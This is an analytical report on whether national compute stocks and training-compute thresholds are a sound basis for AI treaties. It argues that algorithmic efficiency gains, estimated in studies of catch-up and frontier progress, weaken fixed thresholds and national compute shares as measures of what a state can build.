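# Algorithmic efficiency and the limits of compute as a measure of national AI risk

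## What a national compute measure counts and what it assumes

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers measure it either as the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model or as the number of specialised chips that a company or country has. Several governments have used the operation count to pick out models that need extra scrutiny. Some proposals for an international AI treaty would similarly place heavier duties, such as inspections or limits on training, on states that own or use more compute. But compute does not turn into capability at a fixed rate, because developers keep finding algorithms that reach the same result with fewer operations, and some developers are better at this than others. Such a treaty may therefore place lighter duties on a state with few chips and good engineers than the systems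 it can build would justify.

China is the best-documented example. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that two months later China had about 15% of the performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and the United States about 75%. Yet on Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, R1 trailed the best American model by only 5 points that February, according to Heffernan (2026) in *United States vs China*. In March 2026 the gap between the two countries' best models was 39 points. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly a ninetieth of its estimate for Grok 3, which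 the American company xAI announced a month after R1 and which scores about the same on Epoch's overall index of capability. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has come from the United States, but R1 came closer to the frontier than a one-to-five ratio in computing power would at first suggest.

### Operations, chips and training

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law-journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

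Colossus, xAI's supercomputer and the largest known in March 2025, had 200,000 Nvidia chips and a theoretical peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At that speed it would need just under six days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. An actual training run would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

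A state's compute stock is the AI chips it has installed. Some chips are many times faster than others, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022. *AI Chip Users* (Epoch AI, 2026) starts with the peak number of operations a chip can perform each second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format adequate for much AI work. It divides this by the H100's figure and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

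Training has two phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and for years this phase took nearly all the operations. Post-training then shapes the model using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the developer's software rewards the model for answers that pass some check. Much of the skill of reasoning models such as R1 comes from post-training. Developers also need chips for inference, which means running a finished model for users. A figure for training compute excludes inference, whereas a national stock includes every chip, whatever its use.

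### How an index measures capability

Relating compute to results also requires a measure of capability, and single tests wear out. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a test no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many tests. Its statistical method comes from the theory behind school examinations. Each AI model receives a capability C, each test receives a difficulty D and a slope a, and the three numbers predict a score:

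expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits all these numbers at once to the known results. It can then place two models on one scale even if they have no test in common, provided that other models connect their tests.

The scale is set by convention, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. R1 scores 139.3, with a confidence interval from 136.9 to 141.2. OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days after R1, scores 141.0, with an interval from 138.0 to 142.8. The intervals mostly overlap, so the index provides little basis for ranking either model above the other. A ten-point gap does not correspond to any fixed amount of money or danger, and a single score over many tests can hide unusual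 strength in one dangerous field.

### Why treaty designers like compute

A treaty needs a quantity that inspectors can measure. Compute suits this much better than research talent, which has no unit, or algorithms, which spread through papers and employees' knowledge. Pistillo and colleagues point out that no developer can train a model without compute and that it has an objective unit. A developer can estimate it before a run begins, when a regulator can still step in, and outsiders can verify it afterwards. A threshold also exempts small companies and university groups, because a run near the frontier costs millions of dollars.

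A few companies make and own most of the world's AI compute, which would make a treaty easier to police. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Large installations are also hard to conceal because they use so much electricity. Colossus, for example, needed about as much as 250,000 households.

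Experiments have found regularities, called scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as its training compute, data and size increase together. Performance on practical tasks has broadly improved as these errors have fallen, with occasional surprising leaps. This is the main reason to think that a count of operations, which is only an input, is any guide to a model's capabilities.

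Pistillo and colleagues, however, make a modest version of this case, and they make it for individual models. They recommend a threshold as a filter that triggers closer examination, and they want a procedure for updating it, because better algorithms could sharply reduce the compute that an advanced model needs. The argument applies less well to a national measure. When a regulator's threshold catches a harmless model, an evaluation can show that it is harmless, but a treaty that derives a state's duties directly from its compute has no later step to correct a misleading number.

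### The assumptions between chips and risk

Such a treaty uses chips as a stand-in for risk. This works only if states devote roughly similar proportions of their chips to training advanced models, developers that use more operations get more capable models, and more capable models are more dangerous.

The assumption that a state's largest training run is proportional to its total compute is already doubtful. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, an analysis from May 2026, concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. A state that concentrates a small stock on one or two companies could therefore mount a larger training run than one would expect from its total. The assumption that danger rises with capability also has exceptions. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that training compute does not track every risk and is not a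 precise indicator of harm. Danger also depends on a model's safeguards and the security of the company that holds it.

Algorithmic efficiency weakens the assumption that more operations produce a more capable model. A scaling law describes how performance changes when a developer adds compute and keeps its methods fixed. A developer with better methods can train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Capability therefore depends on C × A, which researchers call effective compute, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Comparing C alone reliably ranks two states only when A is the same in both or differs much less than C does.

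Epoch's figures show that A can vary a great deal. R1 and Grok 3 are one example, and two American models are another. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, while xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, scores 147.4 on an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, more than seven times as many. Epoch labels both of these compute estimates speculative. R1 is also a reasoning model and the version of Grok 3 in the index is not, so part of the ninetyfold difference between them reflects a new kind of post-training that xAI could adopt and later did. Pairs picked for their contrast, like these, overstate the usual difference between two competent developers, but they are enough to show that the number of operations alone does not determine which model scores higher.

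### The national shares

Pilz and colleagues gathered public information on about 500 AI supercomputers. They included a system if it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine when it began operating. In March 2025, the American systems totaled 850,000 H100-equivalents, the Chinese 110,000 and those in the European Union 50,000. The dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity. The researchers think the distribution between countries is broadly representative, but they warn that one additional system can shift it noticeably. For example, China's share in their data reached about 40% at the start of 2022, and they cannot say whether that was real or a result of limited data.

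Later figures of 75% and 15% offer less confirmation than they seem to, because they rely on Epoch AI, whose researchers helped compile the Pilz dataset. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a slide from the Japanese bank, gives these shares for 2025–26, with the European Union below 5%, and credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) also use Epoch's data, and they treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because these include only verified systems.

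The newest estimate instead follows chips through customs records and adds what China produces itself. It comes from a data explorer launched on 27 October 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. By this count, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays the data, breaks the figures down by year through June 2026. The American share of new compute was 60–63% annually from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

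| Source | Period | What it covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | Known AI supercomputers by location, 10–20% of world capacity | about 75% | about 15% |
| MUFG | 2025–26 | "Frontier AI compute", from Epoch and Federal Reserve figures | 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI | 2022 to June 2026 | Chips supplied, from customs and production data | 72% | about 10% |

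The 15% figure describes supercomputers in operation, while the 10% figure is a total of deliveries over more than four years, so the difference between them does not prove that China's position worsened. The yearly American shares are better evidence of a widening gap because they come from one series.

Comparisons of national compute also depend on the unit. The American machines in the Pilz dataset are about 5 times as powerful as the Chinese ones in 16-bit arithmetic, and nearly 8 times as powerful in H100-equivalents, which count each chip at the lowest precision it supports. In the customs data, China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the compute, because the chips it received were weaker on average. A treaty would have to specify the unit, and states would have reason to argue over the choice.

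### What the counts miss

All these shares describe where chips are or where they went, not who uses them. Many supercomputers rent out capacity over the internet, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they work with. In April 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two independent methods, adding up chips and working back from what Chinese models need. That is about 16% of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But ChinaTalk attributed more than a third of the Chinese total to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and without those the share falls to 11% or less. Both percentages are rough, since the counts date from different months and ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to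 within an order of magnitude, but they suggest that how a measure treats rented chips matters about as much as the quality of its data.

Some chips are missing from the records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The records can also overstate the number of working chips. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* cautions that chips may take additional time to come online in data centres after delivery.

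Even a complete inventory would describe chips only by their speed at arithmetic. Their usefulness also depends on how much memory they have, how fast they can read it and exchange data with one another, and, according to ChinaTalk, on software. These factors matter most for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in one year the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Two states with equal stocks in H100-equivalents could therefore differ widely in how many agents they can run at once.

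## How efficiency gains affect fixed thresholds and national shares

Effective compute (E) corrects a raw count of operations or chips (C) for algorithmic efficiency (A):

E = C × A

A is the number of operations that a reference method needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the number that a newer method needs to reach the same level. If developers needed 9 × 10²⁴ operations to reach a certain score in one year and 3 × 10²⁴ the year after, A rose from 1 to 3, and both training runs have an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁴. *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), measures A in effective FLOP per FLOP. An A of 3 means that one operation now achieves as much as three did in the reference year.

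A can be calculated only after someone chooses a reference and a measure of performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on compute in AI regulation, therefore calls effective compute a relative metric. Effective compute tracks risk only as well as the chosen performance measure does, and it is harder to measure than a plain count of operations.

### Equal and unequal gains

Suppose that state X has 16 units of compute and state Y has 1. Both start with A equal to 1, and each puts all its compute into a single training run. Suppose that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen once its effective compute reaches 2 units. At the start, only X can build such a model. The table shows what happens as efficiency improves while raw compute stays at 16 and 1.

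| Change in efficiency | Effective compute of X | Effective compute of Y | Ratio | Y's share | Can Y build the dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1 | 16 | 6% | No |
| A triples in both states | 48 | 3 | 16 | 6% | Yes |
| A quadruples in Y only | 16 | 4 | 4 | 20% | Yes |

The ratio between the two states follows from the definition:

E(X) / E(Y) = [C(X) / C(Y)] × [A(X) / A(Y)]

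When both states improve by the same factor, the factor cancels out and the raw ratio of 16 still accurately reflects their relative positions. When only Y improves, the effective ratio falls to 4, but the ratio of chip counts stays at 16. Inspectors would then credit Y with 6% of the two states' compute, although 20% would better describe what it can train.

Y can build the dangerous model once C(Y) × A(Y) reaches 2, regardless of X's efficiency. A limit written as a fixed number of operations therefore goes out of date even if all states improve at the same speed. A national share becomes misleading only if some states improve more than others.

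### What happens to a fixed threshold

In the example, a treaty banning training runs of 2 units or more would at first have covered exactly the runs large enough to produce the dangerous model. After efficiency triples, that model takes only two-thirds of a unit, so Y can train it legally using two-thirds of its chips.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines the same problem for a proposed international agreement. States would ban training above a compute threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and verify that nobody uses those chips for a banned run. As better algorithms reduce the operations needed to train a dangerous model, negotiators have to lower the threshold, and eventually such a run fits on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough for such a run, Barnett thinks governing AI through compute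 would probably become infeasible.

How long a fixed limit works depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, for which Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If negotiators set the limit at a tenth of the operations that a dangerous model now needs, that margin lasts about two years at 3-fold a year and less than seven months at 60-fold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors would have to monitor a growing amount of compute or begin with a large amount. Barnett also expects that governments would need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. A limit on chips might restrict some of this research, since, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes, researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

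*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to enforce an international moratorium through compute, already acknowledged that a threshold might become unviable as advanced models became smaller and cheaper to build.

Opinions also differ on which way a threshold should move. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the compute needed for a particular capability falls over time, while the compute needed for a frontier model rises because leading developers keep scaling up. Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering a threshold meant to catch every model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), and keep raising one meant to catch only the most advanced models.

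In response to DeepSeek's success, van der Geest (2025) proposed in *Bigger Might Not Be Better* that regulators compare each model with the best models of its time. DeepSeek's R1 supports the case against fixed thresholds, because Epoch AI estimates that its training took less than half the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties. But a purely relative rule would stop covering dangerous models once better ones came out, even though a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen would be no safer than before.

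### Who reaches a new capability first

Efficiency gains reduce the cost of existing capabilities and also raise what the largest developers can achieve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put both changes into one model. A developer spends i dollars, which buy b operations at current hardware prices, and the developer's algorithms turn those operations into performance p:

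b = f(i), p = g(b), and so p = g(f(i))

Cheaper hardware gives developers more compute per dollar, and better algorithms give them more performance per unit of compute. Either improvement lets them reach a fixed level of performance for less money (the access effect) or a higher level with a fixed budget (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. A developer who still had $1,000 in 2021 could attempt something harder. A national measure of compute can include the effect of cheaper hardware, because it counts any extra chips a state buys, but it does not include gains from better algorithms.

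Pilz, Heim and Brown then describe how large investors, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with small budgets reach a new capability. At first nobody can reach it. One round of efficiency gains improves everyone's performance, but only the large investors were close enough to reach the capability as a result. Another round lets the companies with moderate budgets reach it, and the individuals and academics follow later. By then the large investors have better models, because every round improved their performance too.

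States X and Y would follow the same pattern. Suppose that a more advanced capability needs 40 units of effective compute and that A triples every year in both states. X reaches 40 units during the first year. Y reaches it during the fourth, about two and a half years after X, and by then X has 640. The delay in years is log 16 / log 3, which depends only on the compute ratio and the speed of progress, so a harder capability would arrive later in both states but with the same delay between them. If efficiency rose 60-fold a year, Y would be only about eight months behind. Faster progress also shortens the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors, which Pilz, Heim and Brown regard as a critical period in which governments can prepare defences.

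This version of the model unrealistically keeps every developer's spending constant. Leading developers have increased their spending much faster than others, and Epoch AI argued in an essay published soon after R1's release that better algorithms encourage this by making very large training runs more rewarding. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly, which fits this argument, though investors may have had other reasons to spend more. If X responds to the tripling of efficiency by raising its compute from 16 units to 64, Y's national share falls from 6% to less than 2%, even though Y's effective compute has tripled and it can now build the pathogen model.

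Another simplification is that developers can use only the models they train themselves. They can also rent access to other companies' models, download published ones, such as Meta's Llama 2 (2023), or steal them. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, according to Barnett, but only a few to run. Once a developer has published a dangerous model, a state such as Y does not have to wait two and a half years to get the capability, and neither its C nor its A would reflect the change.

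The leader's advantage can also disappear where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a large investor gains almost nothing from using more compute on that task, and smaller investors catch up.

### Whether a state's level or its rank matters

If a model is dangerous once it can do one particular thing, efficiency gains that every state shares are the more serious problem. When efficiency triples everywhere, Y's share of compute stays at 6%. A treaty that assigned duties by share would not increase Y's duties, although Y can now build the dangerous model. Using shares of effective compute instead of raw compute would not help, since Y's share would still be 6%.

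Rank matters more when the outcome depends on beating an opponent. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest that large investors could use their better models to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Y's hacking model would then do less damage while X stayed ahead, and a treaty based on an effective ratio of 16 would overstate X's protection if the true ratio were 4. Pilz, Heim and Brown are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design.

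Some biological models also require very little compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown estimate that training AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took 10²⁰ operations. That is about a thousandth of the figure for GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A single H100 running at its peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second would finish in little more than a day. No national measure of compute could separate states that can train such a model from those that cannot.

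For capabilities that favour the attacker, the parties to a treaty need to know what each state can build. Relative compute is mainly useful for predicting where a new danger will appear first, and that prediction fails if a state's more efficient algorithms more than make up for its having less compute.

### Whether efficiency gains reach everyone

The order in which developers reach a capability also depends on whether efficiency gains reach all of them equally, which Pilz, Heim and Brown themselves doubt. They expect the largest investors to gain more because those investors can hire the best researchers and increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI, for example, published details of GPT-2's architecture and data in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. If the largest investors do gain more, a state with little compute would usually also have a lower A, and its raw share would overstate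 what it can do.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted each model's result on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, its release period and its developer, and attributed what remained to the individual model. They then converted each effect into an equivalent amount of compute:

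M = 10^(δ / β)

Here δ is the effect of a period or developer on the log-odds of a correct answer, and β is the effect of ten times more compute. With δ = 0.692 for the latest period and β = 0.789, M is about 7.5, so developers in general needed about 7.5 times less compute for the same result than they had about two years earlier. The corresponding figure was 11 on a set of hard mathematics problems, so the estimate of A depends on the test even when the method is the same.

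Individual developers differed by much more than this. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a baseline of small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Equal access therefore describes companies poorly, but it is less clear whether it also describes countries poorly. The published coefficients imply factors of roughly 2, 7 and 23 for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Qwen and 01.AI, while those for American developers range from about 5 for Meta to about 60 for Microsoft and Nvidia.

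DeepSeek's figure is the lowest of the ten major developers, which is surprising given its reputation. However, the analysis excludes reasoning models such as R1, and several of the estimates are imprecise. Among the major developers' larger models, DeepSeek ranks ahead of Meta and Qwen. Small models trained on a larger model's answers may also look unusually efficient, because the calculation excludes the larger model's compute. A single value of A for a whole country would be even cruder, because models differ widely even within the same company. After adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

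Mertens and colleagues also found that compute matters more at the frontier than below it. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, the best models in the earliest and latest periods of their data, and it accounts for 88% of the later model's performance. These figures rely partly on outside estimates for companies that do not disclose their compute, but the pattern persists without them. The compute that major developers needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold. Shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to that fall. A state's share of raw compute is therefore better evidence of whether it can lead than of whether it can reproduce a capability that others already have.

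Developers may gain unequally even if they all read the same research. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models at a range of sizes using two designs, the LSTM, which was common before 2017, and the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly low level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The gap grows because the Transformer's errors fall faster as compute increases, so developers with large compute budgets gained more from switching to it than those with small ones.

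If an innovation of this kind multiplied efficiency by 10 at X's scale and only by 3 at Y's, the effective ratio between them would rise from 16 to about 53. A raw count would then overstate Y's position relative to X. How often this happens is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues used models of at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and extrapolated to much larger ones. In their tests, a group of later improvements to the Transformer raised efficiency by about the same factor at every scale. Two states that already use Transformers would thus gain unequally only if the gains from further innovations depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves this question to future work because answering it would require comparing frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute.

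Other methods help followers more than leaders. According to the Epoch AI essay, distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper to reproduce. By contrast, the essay predicts that the design changes in DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, will improve performance even in the largest training runs. This difference affects how long an efficiency advantage lasts. If Y quadruples its efficiency with a method that X can copy, X's effective compute soon rises from 16 to 64 against Y's 4, and the raw ratio of 16 is accurate again. But both states can now train the pathogen model with a quarter of the compute it used to require.

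## How fast training algorithms have improved

Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency (A) grows range from about 2-fold to about 60-fold a year. Depending on the rate, state Y could trail state X by two and a half years or by eight months. Researchers cannot observe A directly, so they compare models whose training compute they know and attribute to better algorithms any improvement that the extra compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore becomes an error in the estimate of A. The estimates also differ because some describe how fast the leading developers advance and others how fast everyone else catches up.

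### Estimates from text prediction

Most later work starts from the estimate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. All of them had results on one of three standard collections of text. The measure was loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). A scaling law relates the loss L to the number of parameters in the model, N, and the number of tokens in its training data, D:

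L = L₀ + a / N^α + b / D^β

L₀ is the error that remains however large the model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little data. Researchers fit the constants a, b, α and β to the results.

To allow for better methods, Ho and colleagues augmented this law by replacing N and D with effective values that grow every year:

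N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the rates at which developers learn to do more with each parameter and each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so C ≈ 6ND, and effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff. The two rates of improvement therefore add. If better methods double the effective parameters every 24 months and the effective data every 12 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

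Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. For a halving time of T months, the yearly factor is:

growth of A per year = 2^(12 / T)

This gives a factor of about 2.7 a year, which later authors often round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their formula. The ten that best predicted results not used in the fit gave a similar median of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

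Small differences in the rate become large over a decade. Ho and colleagues calculated that A rose about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but warned that no comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Over ten years, the two ends of their interval for the halving time would give gains of about 340-fold and about 100-million-fold. They also had trouble separating the effects of algorithms and compute, because developers adopted new methods and larger budgets at the same time.

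The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepted that this objection might be devastating. He also reported a new interval for the 2024 estimate, based on updated data, of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The assumption is a further problem for a treaty, because a single worldwide rate cannot be used to identify which states are more efficient.

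The analysis by Mertens and colleagues allows for differences between developers. Their estimates of the progress that developers share convert to roughly 2.7-fold a year, or 3.3-fold on hard mathematics problems. This is close to the figure from text prediction, although Mertens and colleagues used later models and a different kind of test. With company-specific methods included, the rate for major developers was about 7-fold a year. Estimates may therefore disagree partly because some count only the methods that everyone has.

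The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training algorithms become 2 to 6 times more efficient each year. It cites a 2024 study for this range, which is the same as Ho and colleagues' original interval, so the report adds little independent support for their estimate.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

A model's loss on old collections of text is only a rough guide to what it can do for a user. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Ho and four other researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind measured capability with the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed a straight-line relationship:

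capability = k × ln(training compute) + q

Here k is the capability a developer gains from more compute with unchanged methods, and q is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers needed families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. They had enough data for only three, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. They could then calculate q for each frontier model, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

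e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The range around this figure is 1-fold to 50-fold, mainly because of uncertainty about k. A low k means compute adds little capability, so a given improvement in methods is worth a great deal of compute. With k at 0.20, the value for Llama 2, the estimate is 4-fold a year. With k at 0.12, the value for Llama 3.1, it is 20-fold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they instead estimated k from all the models with known compute, the estimate fell to about 3-fold, but this method probably attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute.

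By the same calculation, better algorithms added about 0.3 units of capability a year with compute held constant, while the frontier as a whole advanced by 0.55 units a year. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. At these rates, algorithms would account for a little over half of recent frontier progress, but the estimate of their contribution ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

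An appendix to the paper uses a more direct method that needs no value for k. The researchers took a narrow band of capability, identified the first model in it and each later model that had used less compute than any before it, and measured how fast the minimum fell. Across ten overlapping bands, the yearly fall ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They considered these figures less reliable than their main estimate because each was based on only a handful of models. For example, Grok 4 used roughly five times as much compute as GPT-5, which was released a month later. That would imply a yearly fall of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold. More likely, xAI had used an unusually large amount of compute on Grok 4.

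### Catching up and moving the frontier

The direct method measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that a model has already reached. Frontier progress is how much further the leading developers get on a given compute budget because their methods have improved. It is harder to measure because it requires estimating what old methods would have achieved with today's budgets, and nobody has trained models that way.

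The highest widely cited estimate of catch-up progress comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each of a series of scores, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. On the median line, training compute fell 16-fold a year. When he averaged the lines, giving more weight to scores with more models, the yearly drop was 57-fold.

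The gap between these two numbers comes largely from a single threshold. The compute needed to reach a score of 45 fell at a rate of about 30,000-fold a year, because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that score a week after Grok 3 with far less compute. Scher points out that nobody made a tenfold algorithmic advance in that week. Leaving out this threshold and keeping his other weights lowers the average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. Errors in the compute estimates also tend to raise the rate, because the method picks the model with the least estimated compute at each score, and some models appear to use little compute only because someone underestimated it.

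A critic on the forum LessWrong argued that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, both widely thought inefficient, had caused the result. When Scher removed both, the average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Their forecasts ended up similar. Scher predicted that the compute needed to reach a score of 65 would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the critic predicted about 13-fold. Scher's overall estimate of catch-up progress was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

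Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on tests. At that pace, the compute needed for training would fall around 40-fold a year. However, the newer model is a reasoning model, so Alibaba moved part of the compute from training to use.

There are good reasons to expect followers to improve faster than the frontier. One is that they can distill existing models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT and took about 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute Google had already used to train BERT. Followers also know that the goal is achievable, and they often know roughly how the leader reached it. The first developer to reach a capability usually doesn't do so in the cheapest way, since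 speed may matter more to it than cost.

Distillation helps much less at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to learn from. Catch-up rates therefore apply only to capabilities that some model already has. However, if extra compute brings diminishing gains at the frontier, a better algorithm could be worth an enormous amount of compute there. Scher was unsure how strongly this applies to practical tasks, as opposed to text prediction.

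If a treaty aims to prevent states from reproducing a known dangerous capability, the rate of catch-up progress determines how long a limit on compute will stay effective. The rate of frontier progress is the relevant one for predicting which state will reach a new capability first. The range of 3-fold to 60-fold that Barnett cites for compute thresholds mixes the two rates, since its lower end comes from Ho's work on text prediction and its upper end from Scher's work on catching up.

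### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues first tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with ablations, changing one component of a small Transformer at a time and measuring how much compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from the LSTM, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with 21.7-fold if the individual gains are multiplied, because some of the improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances for innovations they did not test, such as better training data, the researchers could account for less than 100-fold.

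To compare the LSTM and the Transformer across scales, they fitted the part of the loss that a developer can reduce:

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, which is why the gap between them widens. Setting the two curves equal shows that switching reduces compute by a factor proportional to C^0.28, where C is the compute the developer would have used on an LSTM. That factor roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in C.

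In 2020, Kaplan and others at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following that advice would train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and others at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so each would roughly triple. The new rule, known as Chinchilla scaling after one of DeepMind's models, saves little compute in small training runs and more in very large ones.

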